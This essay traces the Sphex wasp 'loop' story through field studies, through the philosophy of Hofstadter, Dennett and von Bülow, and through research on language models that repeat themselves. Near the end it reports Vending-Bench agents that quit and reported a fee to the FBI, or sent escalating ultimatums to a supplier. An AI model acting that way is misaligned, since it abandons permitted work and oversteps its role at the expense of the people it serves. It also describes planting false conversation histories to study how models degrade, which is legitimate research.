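Suppose a look inside the nest takes the wasp 6 seconds, fetching displaced prey takes 24, and losing a nest cell wastes five hours of work, or 18,000 seconds. Suppose also that each time she is at the entrance with her prey, there is a 1 in 200 chance that something has gone wrong inside since she last looked, and that she'll lose the cell if she drags the prey in without noticing. She then loses an average of 18,000 ÷ 200 = 90 seconds of work each time she skips the look.

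Looking costs 6 seconds plus the risk that the prey moves while she is below. Call that risk $p$. If the prey moves, she has to spend 24 seconds fetching it, and then she is back where she started. So the average time $T$ that she spends if she always looks is

$$T = 6 + p\,(24 + T), \quad\text{which gives}\quad T = \frac{6 + 24p}{1 - p}.$$

| Chance that the prey moves during a visit | Cost of always looking | Cost of dragging it straight in |
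|---|---|---|
| 2% (level ground) | 6.6 seconds | 90 seconds |
| 50% (a slope) | 36 seconds | 90 seconds |
| 90% (a steep slope) | 276 seconds | 90 seconds |
| 100% (an experimenter) | no end | 90 seconds |

With these numbers, always looking is the better rule as long as the prey moves in fewer than about 74% of visits. The formula doesn't include how many times the wasp has already looked, so her fortieth look is worth as much as her first if the risks stay the same.

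Forty displacements in a row would be strong evidence that the risks are not the same, and a wasp with even a simple counter could make crude use of it. But on level ground, even five in a row would happen only about once in 300 million deliveries. A wasp would gain practically nothing from being ready for that, so natural selection is unlikely to favor a counter there, though it might on steep ground.

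This lets us identify, before testing the wasp, the conditions her rule suits, namely places where prey seldom moves and nobody keeps moving it. We can also predict that wasps from colonies on steep slopes should stop repeating themselves sooner than wasps of the same species from level ground. Keijzer's survey contains no such comparison.

The conclusion depends on the numbers. If something went wrong in the burrow only once in 10,000 times, dragging the prey straight in would lose the wasp 1.8 seconds on average, and even the first repeat would waste time. The example shows that a good rule can include repeating a check for ever. Whether this is true for real wasps depends on risks that someone would have to measure in the field.

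### What the same wasps remember

Teschner saw prey keep moving without an experimenter when a wasp he had numbered 91 nested on a steep sandy slope. Six times she brought her caterpillar up to the hole and let go to turn round, and each time it slid before she could catch it again. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it to a point above the hole, braked it with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in. The four rules would not produce this, and neither would a counter that just cancelled the visit, because she changed both her grip and where she put the caterpillar. Teschner took it as evidence that at least some individuals can develop a new method, but this was a single wasp, and she might have found the method by luck.

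The evidence on memory is much stronger, and some of it comes from a species that repeats itself in the cricket test. *A. adriaansei*, the wasp Baerends studied, keeps several nests going at once. She digs a burrow, puts in one caterpillar, lays an egg, closes the nest and goes to work on another. A day or more later she returns without prey, then brings one or two caterpillars. Later she visits again without prey, brings three or four more caterpillars, sometimes more than that, and closes the nest for good.

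Baerends wanted to know whether a wasp learned anything on the visits she made without a caterpillar. He replaced natural burrows with plaster nests that he could open to change what was inside. The wasps adjusted their deliveries to the size of the larva and the number of caterpillars left. One inspection influenced a wasp's deliveries for the rest of that day and sometimes the next, even though she tended other nests in between.

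These inspections differ from the brief visit in the cricket test, so they don't prove that the brief visit is an inspection too. But they do rule out a total lack of memory as the explanation for the loop, because the same species that can repeat a visit twenty times within minutes can remember the contents of a nest overnight. More likely, any memory the wasp has of the last visit has little influence on whether she makes the next one.

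Jeremy Field, William Foster and colleagues recently studied digger wasps on heathland in Surrey. The University of Exeter reported that mothers could remember up to nine nests at a time, in bare sand that contained hundreds of other females' nests. They fed their young in order of age and adjusted the order if one died. According to the University of Cambridge, the mothers also delayed feeding offspring that had received more food at the first visit, which let them start new offspring sooner. Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling* reports that 1.5% of 1,293 deliveries, or about nineteen, went to the wrong nest.

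Nobody knows yet how the wasps do this, as BBC News' *Scientists reveal 'remarkable' wasp memory* noted. They might follow fairly simple rules, such as returning to whichever nest has gone longest without food. But the rules would need a separate memory for each nest, including what the wasp found or delivered there, which is a lot more than the single number in the counter.

Wasps also learn the surroundings of their nests, and experiments on this can show both memory and rigidity. *An 'instinct for learning'*, a review of how bees, wasps and ants learn where their nests are, describes a famous trial by Tinbergen. He put a ring of pine cones around a wasp's nest and moved the ring after she left. When she came back, she used the moved cones to guide her search, so her memory of them led her to the wrong place. Cormons and Zeil (2023), in *Digger wasps Microbembex monodonta SAY (Hymenoptera,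 Crabronidae) rely exclusively on visual cues*, found that a female of another species of digger wasp could get within a few centimetres of her hidden burrow even when they masked smells, sounds and the feel of the ground. She used nearby landmarks, but only if she could also see the wider view.

### Where wasps do get stuck

Wasps can lose more through rigid behaviour than they do in the cricket test. In the 1920s, Edward Reinhard and the Jesuit priest John Frisch watched great black wasps, *Sphex pensylvanicus*, nesting in the stone wall of a greenhouse in Maryland. The two men plugged three burrows and left for five days. When they came back, they found 252 katydids (large green relatives of crickets) in a heap below, which Frisch called "a monument to the wasp's stupidity". The three wasps had kept bringing prey, dropping it when they couldn't get in, and going off for more, at an average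 of almost seventeen katydids each per day.

Lechner (2022), in *The Stubborn Tenacity of Female Sphex pensylvanicus*, disputed that judgement after watching the same species behind a retaining wall in Iowa for fifteen years. Frisch had never seen a wasp try to recover a dropped katydid. Lechner blocked the wasps' entrances, took katydids away from them 56 times, and held the prey out in his fingers. Three wasps flew off and six made a half-hearted approach. The other 47 times, the wasp tried vigorously to get her prey back, usually by landing on his hand, straddling the katydid and beating her wings. He once stole the same katydid three times. The wasp recovered it after the first two thefts, once climbing his trouser leg to gain height for take-off, and flew it back to the blocked wall each time. After the third theft she struggled for it again, but left when he shook her off and dropped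 it.

This shows that the Maryland wasps' failure to retrieve prey isn't universal in the species. It is weaker evidence that the wasps aren't stupid, because a wasp that repeatedly flies a katydid back to a blocked hole is also persisting in something that isn't working. One of Lechner's wasps struggled with a blockage of cloth rags for over five and a half minutes, flew away with her prey, came back about a minute later and tried again. In nature, this might be a sensible way to deal with a bit of fallen earth. Lechner acknowledged that if he had blocked the wall and gone away, he too might have found hundreds of katydids at the bottom.

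Nest building offers a more controlled test. *An Investigation of the Mechanisms Underlying Nest Construction in the Mud Wasp* (Smith, 1978) describes an Australian *Paralastor* wasp that builds a curved mud funnel over the entrance to her burrow. The funnel ends in a downward-facing bell, and the inside of the bell is so smooth that parasitic wasps fall out. When Smith broke the funnels of twelve wasps back to earlier stages, all twelve rebuilt them. He did this seven times to one wasp, and she showed no sign of slowing down.

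Rebuilding is a sensible response to a broken funnel, so it is not clear evidence of the rigidity in the *Sphex* story. Smith's other experiments are more revealing. A wasp normally builds the stem straight up to about three centimetres and then starts the curve. If Smith raised the ground around the stem before that point, she built higher to make up for it. If he raised it after the curve was started, all four wasps he tested carried on as before and ran the bell into the soil. Stem length apparently triggers the next stage of building and has no influence after that.

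Smith concluded that the wasp has no mental picture of a finished funnel. Each completed stage is the stimulus for the next, so the state of the funnel shows how far she has got. The same idea fits the cricket test. Prey lying in the right place by the entrance signals that the wasp has reached the last step, and moving it removes that signal.

When Smith made holes in the necks of nearly finished funnels, four wasps examined the damage, went in and out of their nests many times, and after delays of up to twenty hours began a second complete funnel on top of the first, starting from the hole. Smith thought the hole in the mud had set off the building sequence because it resembled the hole in the ground where a funnel normally starts. But these wasps couldn't reach the hole from inside without losing their grip. Four others, whose funnels he had damaged earlier in construction, filled the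 hole with a few pellets of mud. So did a wasp with an unusually narrow funnel, who could brace her legs against its sides.

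## What did Hofstadter and Dennett argue from the wasp, and does it survive the correction?

Hofstadter used the wasp to ask what people have that she lacks, and his answer became a theory of consciousness. Dennett asked whether people are just more complex versions of the wasp, and whether that would leave them any freedom worth having. Most of their arguments would hold even if no wasp had ever checked her burrow twice, but some of their claims about insects would not.

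### Hofstadter's loop detector

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter argued that the wasp fails because, whatever rudimentary symbols her brain has, she cannot see several events as cases of one kind if she has no category for that kind yet. People do this easily. After three or four rounds, a person in the wasp's position would form the category "times my cricket moved while I was below". They could then wonder what was moving the cricket, and what would happen if they took it straight down.

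In the 1982 essay, which he reprinted as "On the Seeming Paradox of Mechanizing Creativity", Hofstadter described the human advantage as a general sensitivity to patterns. He demonstrated it by using the word "unanticipated" five times in quick succession and then remarking that the reader had just noticed the repetition. Neither genes nor schooling prepares anyone for that repetition. He imagined a kind of "loop detector" in the head that fires whenever a person gets into any kind of rut. He also proposed that consciousness is "simply the possession of antisphexishness to the highest possible degree".

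On this view, sphexishness comes in degrees, so the later wasp tests barely weaken the theory. A wasp that stops checking after five rounds is slightly less sphexish than one still checking after fifteen, and both are far more sphexish than a person.

A bigger problem is that many loops are harmless. As von Bülow points out in *Sphexishness and Capability* (2004), people breathe in and out all day and go to bed every night, and nobody should want to break out of those patterns. An animal that stopped every repetition it detected would soon die. To stop only the harmful ones, the wasp would need to notice repetition and also have some information about what its behaviour is for.

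A creature can also notice a rut without leaving it. Von Bülow mentions compulsive people who know they shouldn't wash their hands again but still find it hard to stop. A wasp with a simple counter would leave the rut without anything most people would call noticing. Hofstadter's term covers both noticing and leaving, so it's unclear which he thought made a creature conscious. The hand-washer is surely conscious of what she is doing, which suggests that noticing matters more. Hofstadter could reply that she is antisphexish in the rest of her life. But then a single loop is weak evidence about whether any creature is conscious, including the wasp.

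### Can the detector get into a rut?

If the loop detector is a mechanism, it can presumably get stuck too. A second detector could watch the first, but it would need a third to watch it, and so on. Smith notes that Hofstadter's essay discusses the halting problem, which bears on this. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop.

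Suppose somebody had a perfect detector for whether a program will stop. A programmer could then write a program that runs the detector on its own code and does the opposite of what the detector predicts. The program runs forever if the detector predicts that it will stop, and stops if the detector predicts that it will run forever. The detector is wrong either way, so a perfect one cannot exist.

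No machine can therefore be completely antisphexish. Hofstadter answers that antisphexishness is a matter of degree, so a mechanism can have a great deal of it without having it perfectly. His definition of consciousness requires only the highest *possible* degree. People also fail to notice many of their own ruts, so a machine's failure to notice some of its own does not show that people have something no machine could have.

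The halting problem is also a poor model of what happens to the wasp. The four rules that reproduce her behaviour end after one visit if nobody interferes, so even a perfect detector that examined only those rules under normal conditions would predict that she finishes. She loops because an experimenter keeps moving the cricket. To detect the loop, she would have to notice that the cricket now moves every time, and a crude count of repetitions would help her more than a perfect analysis of her own rules.

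### Dennett's larger wasp

Dennett's argument in *Elbow Room* depends on a distinction between form and meaning. A smoke alarm, for example, responds to particles in the air and not to danger, so burnt toast sets it off. An engineer can add a heat sensor to prevent some false alarms, but the improved alarm still responds to physical traces of a fire and not to the fact that the house is burning down. Dennett thought that brains are in the same position. Smith sets out the argument in five steps, roughly as follows:

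1. To avoid sphexishness, a creature must respond to what things mean.
2. A physical system can respond only to form, such as shape or structure.
3. Form does not determine meaning.
4. Human minds are physical systems.
5. Therefore, human minds cannot avoid sphexishness.

Dennett found this less bleak than it sounds, because he thought a physical system can come very close to responding to meaning. In *An Overview of My Work in Philosophy* (2010), he wrote that evolution could design brains to do the right thing "with high reliability". He described brains as syntactic engines that can mimic semantic engines. They work on form but behave nearly as well as something that worked on meaning. People would then be sphexish only in rare or subtle ways.

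Even so, the conclusion frightens people. In a paper in German, von Bülow asks whether, if natural laws determine all our thoughts and actions, there might be beings who could manipulate us as easily as the biologist manipulates the wasp. The philosopher Richard Double titled a 1988 paper "Fear of Sphexishness", and Keijzer lists it among the works in which the wasp story appears.

Dennett replied that the wasp is a misleading model for the human case because she is too simple. An experimenter needs to know only one fact about the wasp in the story to keep her busy all afternoon. To control a person that way, the experimenter would need to know an enormous number of facts, many of which would change as the person learned. The person might also notice the experimenter and resist. A mechanism can be good at detecting interference, so being a mechanism doesn't by itself make anyone easy to fool.

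This helps with the fear of being a dupe, but less with the fear that freedom is only an appearance. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this complaint in his London Review of Books review, *Why would Mother Nature bother*. He wrote that everyone agrees people seem to be free agents, and that determinists worry this appearance may be an illusion. He read Dennett as defending talk of free agents because it is useful, which leaves no room to ask whether it is also true.

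Dennett thought that people who can foresee trouble, learn from mistakes and resist manipulation have all the freedom they have good reason to want, which his book's subtitle calls *The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting*. Someone who wants their choices to be free of physical causes will not accept this. The wasp tests can't settle that disagreement, because Fodor and Dennett both knew that people are far more flexible than wasps.

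### Does form get anywhere near meaning?

Smith doubted that "form" and "meaning" keep the same sense throughout the argument. The form of a sentence obviously does not determine its meaning, because the same words can mean different things in different contexts. But the meaning the wasp misses is more like evidence, or what a situation gives her reason to conclude, and it is much less obvious that physical facts fail to determine this kind of meaning. Smoke means fire, for example, and physical facts seem to be enough to make that true.

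Dennett had earlier argued from size, claiming in 1978 that any behaviour controlled by a finite mechanism must be "tropistic", meaning an automatic response to a stimulus. Smith replied that a finite mechanism can still be very large. If we multiply the number of nanoseconds in the longest human life by the number of cubic ångströms within thirty parsecs of the earth, and then by the number of physical states each cubic ångström can be in, the result is still finite. A finite mechanism could therefore, in principle, have a suitable response ready for every situation a person might meet. Nobody could build it, but that is an argument from physical feasibility, the kind Descartes had made.

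Smith also considered a more mathematical version. The sentences of a language with finitely many symbols can all go in one endless list, shortest first, but the real numbers cannot. Since there is at least one truth about each real number, there are more truths than sentences, and a mind that thinks in such a language must miss some of them. Smith replied that missing a truth makes a creature sphexish only if that truth would matter to what it does, and that nobody has shown that any of the missing ones would. The wasp, by contrast, fails to use a fact that a single small number could record.

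Howard Robinson attacked the argument from the other side in his introduction to *Objections to Physicalism*. He accepted that form alone doesn't produce meaning, but denied that it could even come close. A perfect forgery of a banknote is not almost legal tender, because printing isn't what makes a note legal tender. Robinson thought that a system which works only on form likewise has no meaning at all, however well it behaves. Dennett could reply that people find it useful to interpret such a system *as if* it had meaning. But interpreting something is already a meaningful act, so the interpreter must have real meaning.

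A reply can be drawn from Dennett's earlier paper *Cognitive Wheels*. He asked how anything in the head could mean "cookie" or "pain", and answered that it must interact with everything else in the head as it would if it had that meaning. He called this "the only way of endowing that thing with that meaning". If so, a system whose parts interact in the right way can't lack meaning, and one whose parts interact in nearly the right way has something close to meaning, without an outside interpreter having to supply it.

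Philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas reject this too. They hold that a concept such as "triangle" applies to every possible triangle, while any image or brain state is only a particular thing that resembles some of them. On their view people have concepts and wasps don't, and this difference in kind lets people get out of ruts. They attribute human ruts to injury, emotion, prejudice or ignorance. They also deny that we infer that we have concepts from how flexibly we behave. The cricket test therefore can't help either side, because human foolishness wouldn't count against our having concepts and clever behaviour by a wasp wouldn't prove that she has them.

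### The wasp and the midnight snack

Dennett put the wasp to a different use in his paper on the frame problem. He used the term broadly, for the problem of how a creature that knows a great deal can find the few facts that matter to its next action without going through all the others. He illustrated it with a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers make the next robot work out the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. A third robot labels facts as relevant or irrelevant, and sits outside the room still working through thousands of irrelevant ones in order to ignore them.

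Dennett mentions the wasp when he describes making himself a midnight snack. To judge whether the snack-maker is intelligent, he asks whether the snack-maker would have made the same sandwich if told the turkey was poisoned, or if the knife had been too fragile to spread mayonnaise. A stupid automaton, or the wasp, might go through the same motions regardless.

This test works just as well with an imaginary wasp, and the real one passes part of it. As von Bülow observes, she at least notices when her cricket is missing. She looks for it, finds it and brings it back, rather than returning to the burrow and making pulling movements with nothing in her jaws. But in the rounds when she repeats herself, she isn't affected by how often this has already happened. Fabre's wasp that sealed a robbed burrow, by contrast, does seem to have carried out its routine regardless of what was missing.

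People also respond to some changes and miss others. Dennett points to errors from "force of habit", in which someone following a routine overlooks one important change but responds well to another. He suspected that clever people avoid most disasters less by planning than by remembering stories about fools and checking their progress often. When their habits fail, they can fall back on a deeper understanding. The computer programs he was discussing had only stereotyped scripts for familiar situations. They worked when events matched the script, but otherwise they behaved like insects whose instincts no longer fit the situation. A designer could patch each failure, but the program didn't learn from it.

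### Being unable to learn and failing to learn

Von Bülow uses "sphexish" for people who keep making the same mistake, such as a man who is always late or a wowho keeps taking on more work than she can finish. Smith would object to some of these examples, because for him sphexish behaviour only appears to have reasons, and someone who takes on too much work usually has reasons, if not very good ones. Von Bülow can answer this objection because he distinguishes two ways of being able to do something.

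Von Bülow's example is Otto, who loves Anna but is too frightened to phone and tell her. He keeps picking up the phone but never dials. Von Bülow calls him practically incapable of making the call, because he never does it in situations like this one. But Otto is technically capable of it, because he knows how to dial and talk, and he would call at once if he believed that Anna already loved him and was waiting to hear from him. A creature is technically capable of an action if it could actually come to represent its situation, rightly or wrongly, in a way that would lead it to take that action.

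The same definition works for the wasp, which von Bülow describes as a machine much like the four rules. After fetching the cricket, she always goes into her inspecting state, because she has no state for "already inspected". If she went into her pulling state instead, she would drag the cricket straight into the burrow. So she is technically capable of it, which is why it seems so stupid that she doesn't.

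Von Bülow thinks the wasp has no process that would turn forty failures into a new habit, so he calls her sphexishness "boring". He calls human sphexishness "interesting" because people have the means to learn and still don't. He suggests two causes. A belief may keep a person away from the evidence against it, as when someone with a phobia of lifts avoids them and never finds out that they are safe. A belief may also distort the evidence. If Otto thinks people dislike him for his ugly nose, he takes every unfriendly look as confirmation.

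People can even be wrong about what their rut is. Someone who eats too many sweets may resolve to stop, eat some more, and resolve again. Von Bülow thinks their repeated mistake is the whole cycle, including the resolving. Since resolving has failed every time, a better method would be to stop keeping sweets in the house.

The later tests cast doubt on von Bülow's account of the wasp but not on the distinction. Many wasps started to pull the prey straight in. He would not count this as learning if it happened by chance, but if the earlier rounds caused it, those wasps had the ability he thought they lacked. A wasp that broke out of the routine one day and got stuck in it the next might then be sphexish in the interesting sense, which he had meant mainly for people.

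He also requires the repeated action to be a mistake, meaning that the animal had a better option. It is uncertain whether real wasps do, since nobody has measured how much skipping a visit harms them. He did recognize that the wasp's design might make sense if such interference is too rare or too harmless to be worth preparing for.

### What forty identical rounds could show

Even a wasp that did check forty times might lack any of several abilities, or none of them. Looping is good evidence that an ability is missing only if a creature with that ability would be much less likely to loop. For each ability, the table gives one way a wasp could have it and still loop, one way she could stop looping without it, and a test that would give more evidence.

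| Ability | Looping with it | Escaping without it | A better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the last check | She remembers, but a fresh look is still worth the time | She skips a visit at random | Change what she finds on one visit and watch what she does next |
| Representing the goal | She wants a safe nest and each look seems to help | A counter cancels the visit | Achieve the goal for her and see if she stops |
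| Self-monitoring | She notices the repetition but cannot stop | She skips a visit at random | Put her in several new kinds of rut |
| Concepts | She has them, like a person with a compulsion | A counter cancels the visit | Teach her a rule with some objects and try it with new ones |

The loop is most informative about self-monitoring. If a wasp checks her burrow forty times, any record she keeps of her own repetitions was too weak to change her behavior in those rounds. This is a real finding about one routine, but it would be a failing only if she had something to gain by stopping. A wasp that escapes the loop doesn't necessarily have the ability Hofstadter had in mind. She might only be counting visits, which wouldn't help her with other kinds of repetition, whereas his loop detector is supposed to work on new kinds.

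Achim Stephan's conclusion from the story that the wasps do not remember is a weaker inference. The loop shows only that if a wasp remembered its last check, the memory did not stop it from checking again. Baerends's experiments with plaster nests had already shown that one of the species that repeats the check has a memory that can last overnight.

We can learn even less about goals from the loop, although philosophers have most often used it to draw conclusions about them. Ruth Millikan argued that the wasp doesn't know when she has achieved her purpose. But if her purpose is to make sure that the nest is safe *now*, a look from a minute ago may not achieve it. People who wash their hands compulsively also repeat an action, even though they know exactly what they are trying to achieve.

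Other experiments test more directly whether the wasp responds to goals, with mixed results. The wasps in Baerends's study brought more or fewer caterpillars depending on how many were left in the nest, so something in them tracked whether the larva had enough food. Fabre's wasps, however, closed up empty burrows. Peter Carruthers suggested that the wasp has no conception of the overall goal of the sequence, but these results suggest that she responds to whether a goal is met at some stages of her work and not at others.

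The cricket test provides almost no evidence about whether an animal has concepts, because people who have plenty of concepts also get into loops, and a machine can count to five without having any.

### Which arguments need a real wasp?

Four rules can produce behaviour that looks careful until someone interferes with it, whether or not any real insect follows them. Hofstadter's two terms, Dennett's midnight snack and von Bülow's two kinds of capability depend only on that possibility, so an imaginary wasp is enough for them. None of the five steps in the *Elbow Room* argument mentions a wasp. The correction slightly strengthens Dennett's reply to the fear, because if an experimenter can't reliably control a wasp, controlling a person in the same way should be even harder.

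The argument is different when a philosopher uses the wasp as evidence of how living things work. Hofstadter called her behaviour a "rather shocking revelation of the mechanical underpinning" of something that looks reflective, but an imaginary wasp can't reveal that about a living creature. Real wasps may well be mechanical, since a counter or a bit of randomness is as mechanical as a fixed rule. But then the wasps that escape the loop are just as mechanical, so the loop is not what reveals the mechanism.

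In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett also made a claim about real insects while discussing models of cooperation in which each individual either always cooperates or never does, and cannot learn. He wrote that for insects this was "not much of an oversimplification", because their routines are relatively rigid, or sphexish. A modeller who accepted this because of the wasp story could get the wrong results. Keijzer points out that even the wasps that do get stuck are no evidence that insect behaviour in general is fixed. A wasp may repeat one small step at the burrow and still learn where her nests are and what each needs.

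## Do language models get stuck in loops as the wasp was said to?

Some language models do get stuck in loops, and they repeat themselves more exactly than any wasp. A small reasoning model that always picks the most likely next word will quite often repeat the same sentence until it reaches its length limit. Larger models do this much less. Agents have also spent weeks repeating the same actions, although the newest ones seem to break out of these loops sooner.

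No experimenter has to interfere for this to happen. A model's own earlier text can bring it back to the same place.

### How often models repeat themselves

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the 2024 and 2025 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for high-school students. They collected 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures. All nine models looped at temperature zero. The table gives the results for six of them.

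| Model | Size (billions of adjustable connections) | Answers that looped at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 1.5 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 7 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 32 | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 | 10% |
| QwQ | 32 | 4% |

The criterion for a loop, thirty word-pieces repeated twenty times, is strict in order to exclude ordinary repetition. When the researchers counted any run of ten word-pieces that appeared ten times, nearly all the extra cases they inspected were ordinary repetition, such as a solution that kept using the same formula.

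Developers trained the OpenThinker3 models by distillation, which means training them as "students" on solutions written by a larger "teacher" model, QwQ. A student that had learned perfectly from its teacher would loop as rarely as the teacher does, so the gap between 30% and 4% must come from something the student failed to learn. The smallest OpenThinker3 also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of its answers to the hardest and 13% of its answers to the easiest.

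By contrast, two Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. After reading some of the answers, the researchers offered a preliminary explanation: the models often found the answer and presented it, then kept writing that they were about to produce it. This behavior is closer than anything in the cricket test to Ruth Millikan's description of the wasp as a creature that can't tell when it has achieved its purpose.

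Ordinary chat versions of several of these models hardly looped. A likely reason is that reasoning models learn from text full of restating, backtracking and double-checking. These patterns are useful, but they also give a model many easy ways to return to an earlier point in its reasoning.

### Why an easy step beats a useful one

The model that kept restating how a two-letter word is formed was the smallest OpenThinker3. Pipis and colleagues cut its answer off just before the final loop and had both it and its teacher continue from there. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. The researchers then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 look for any of the insights needed to solve the problem. GPT-5 found at least one insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and in 1 of the student's. So the student gave the useful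 next step almost no probability, rather than having a solution ready and failing to use it.

The researchers proved a small result that shows how this can happen even when the training text usually continues with the useful step. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher takes the useful step 70% of the time and restates something the other 30%. Restating is the same easy step in every problem, but the useful step varies by problem among five candidates. Each candidate is right equally often, and the student cannot tell which one a given problem needs.

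Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever came next. If the student gives restating a probability of $q_0$ and the five candidates $q_1$ to $q_5$, its average penalty is

$$-0.3\log q_0 \;-\; \frac{0.7}{5}\left(\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_5\right).$$

Since the probabilities must add up to one, the penalty is smallest when each equals the overall frequency of its step. Those probabilities are 0.3 for restating and 0.7 ÷ 5 = 0.14 for each candidate. The student still makes progress 70% of the time if it samples from them, but restating is now the most likely step, so greedy decoding picks it every time.

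With only two candidates, each would get 0.35 and greedy decoding would leave the loop, though it might pick the wrong candidate. With three, each would get about 0.23 and the loop would return. Harder steps have more candidates that the model can't distinguish, which fits the finding that harder problems cause more looping.

Raising the temperature breaks the loop without teaching the student anything. The next table applies different temperatures to the example with five candidates.

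| Temperature | Student restates | Student takes the useful step | Perfect learner takes the useful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 84% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 70% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% | 60% |

Raising the temperature brings the student closer to choosing evenly among six options, but its chance of taking the useful step always stays below one in six. A wasp that skipped her check at random would also escape the cricket test by chance.

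The researchers trained a network from scratch on simple mazes to see whether a real one behaves like this. In each maze, an entrance leads to a junction with five corridors, one of which ends at the goal. In the training walks, each move went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the entrance with probability 0.3. The jump is easy to learn, but the network never learned to tell which corridor was right. Under greedy decoding, it went back and forth between the entrance and the junction and reached the goal in only 5.5% of mazes, compared with the 20% expected from picking a corridor at random.

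The researchers also trained a version of the network on walks that sometimes went down wrong corridors. At temperature 1, it reached the goal 72% of the time, but its walks were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. Among the larger reasoning models, students likewise stop looping at higher temperatures but still write much longer answers than their teachers.

This network looped even though its input included its whole walk so far. A learner with access only to its present position would loop just as the wasp's four rules do.

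### Mistakes that come back

A second answer from the smallest OpenThinker3 went wrong in a different way. The problem was to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model correctly worked out that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18. Then it left the last digit out of the other half of the sum and concluded that this digit had to be zero. It wrote that this was impossible, started again, and reached the same contradiction through the same mistake. It did this about five more times before a different mistake got it out of the loop.

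This model was making progress on every round, so the easy-step explanation doesn't fit well. Pipis and colleagues suggest that a model's errors tend to recur whenever it returns to a similar point. They tested this in the maze by changing the training walks so that each one followed a random corridor to the end and returned to try again if the goal wasn't there. The network only had to learn to give each corridor a probability of 0.2. It came close, but it gave some corridors slightly higher probabilities than others, and the most probable corridor was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable option, so the network went down its most-visited corridor almost twelve times on average and found the goal in 44% of mazes. With a little randomness, it found the goal in about 99%.

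Temperature is a good remedy here because the errors are small. Changing the training walks so that they were slightly less likely to revisit corridors worked even better. A network trained on these walks never entered the same corridor twice under greedy decoding, and it solved every maze.

### Repetition makes repetition more likely

Once a loop has started, the model assigns increasing probability to continuing it. In both contest answers, the probability of the most likely next word climbed towards 1 after the final loop began. In the maze, the researchers could produce this effect by making one in every thousand training walks an endless loop. The network behaved normally at first, but after it had gone round a few times, its history looked like the start of one of those rare walks, so it kept going round.

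Repetition strengthens a language model's loop, but it seems to weaken the routine in the many wasps that drop the check after five or ten rounds.

Even a better model can get stuck in a small model's loop. Near the end of its answer about the eight-digit numbers, the small model kept listing the same few sums. When the researchers gave QwQ the text up to that point, it repeated the same loop in every greedy continuation. But when QwQ continued from the earlier contradiction, before the repetition, it spotted the mistake at once every time.

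In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied the same pull in conversations. They wrote a false history in which a user asks a question, the assistant gives a wrong answer, and the user asks again without comment, then let the model reply. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven small open models. After five wrong answers in the history, the three larger models' accuracy on programming problems fell by an average of 36%, or by 45% when the user suggested the wrong solution instead. The researchers had picked problems that each model failed on its first try, so the exact figures may not carry over to easier ones, but the drops on a set of geometry problems were similar.

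Repeating the planted error lowered accuracy further. In three small models, one copy lowered accuracy by 10–42%, depending on the subject, and five copies lowered it by 24–62%. When the models answered wrongly, they also tended to repeat the planted mistake. On graduate-level science questions with four options, one small model's wrong answers matched the planted one 45% of the time after two copies and 94% after five. With three wrong options, about a third would match by chance.

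Surprisingly, a model's accuracy on a question asked alone hardly predicted its accuracy after it had seen the errors. So a repeated wrong answer doesn't show that the model didn't know the right one. This differs from the letter problem, where the student rarely found a useful step even with some randomness.

The pull toward repetition also affects correct answers. Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13 different programs in 50 attempts at one problem. When the history already contained the same correct program five times, it wrote a single program in all 50 attempts. A plausible explanation is that in most text, a speaker who has said something five times will say it a sixth. This is a good prediction about conversations, but a person would probably take the repeated question as a hint that the answer was wrong.

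### Agents that kept going

Long tasks give an agent many more chances to get stuck. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, against $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had runs that failed.

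The failures usually began with the same small misunderstanding. An email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. The attempt produced an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents went off in other directions:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that its business had closed, reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime, and refused to continue.
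- Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that a supplier had cheated it and emailed him every day, with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second.
- o3-mini began typing out the name of a tool instead of actually calling it, and did so for about 1,300 messages.

The o3-mini run looks most like the cricket test. Whenever the model failed to use a tool, the software sent the same sentence telling it to continue, and the model gave almost the same reply each time, describing what it was about to do. Haiku had nearly the opposite problem from the wasp. It checked its stock only once, before the delivery came, and a second check would have ended the dispute.

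Forgetting does not seem to explain these agents' failures. Each could see only its last 30,000 word-pieces and any notes it had saved, but Backlund and Petersson found almost no relation between when a model's memory filled up and when it stopped selling. One model did worse when they gave it a larger memory.

Memory matters in other settings. *DeLoop* (2026) reports how often a small model, Qwen3-8B, looped on 300 interactive tasks when given different amounts of its own history.

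| What the agent could see | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Its full history | 29% | 32% |
| A running summary | 57% | 25% |
| A shortened history, with no summary | 65% | 18% |

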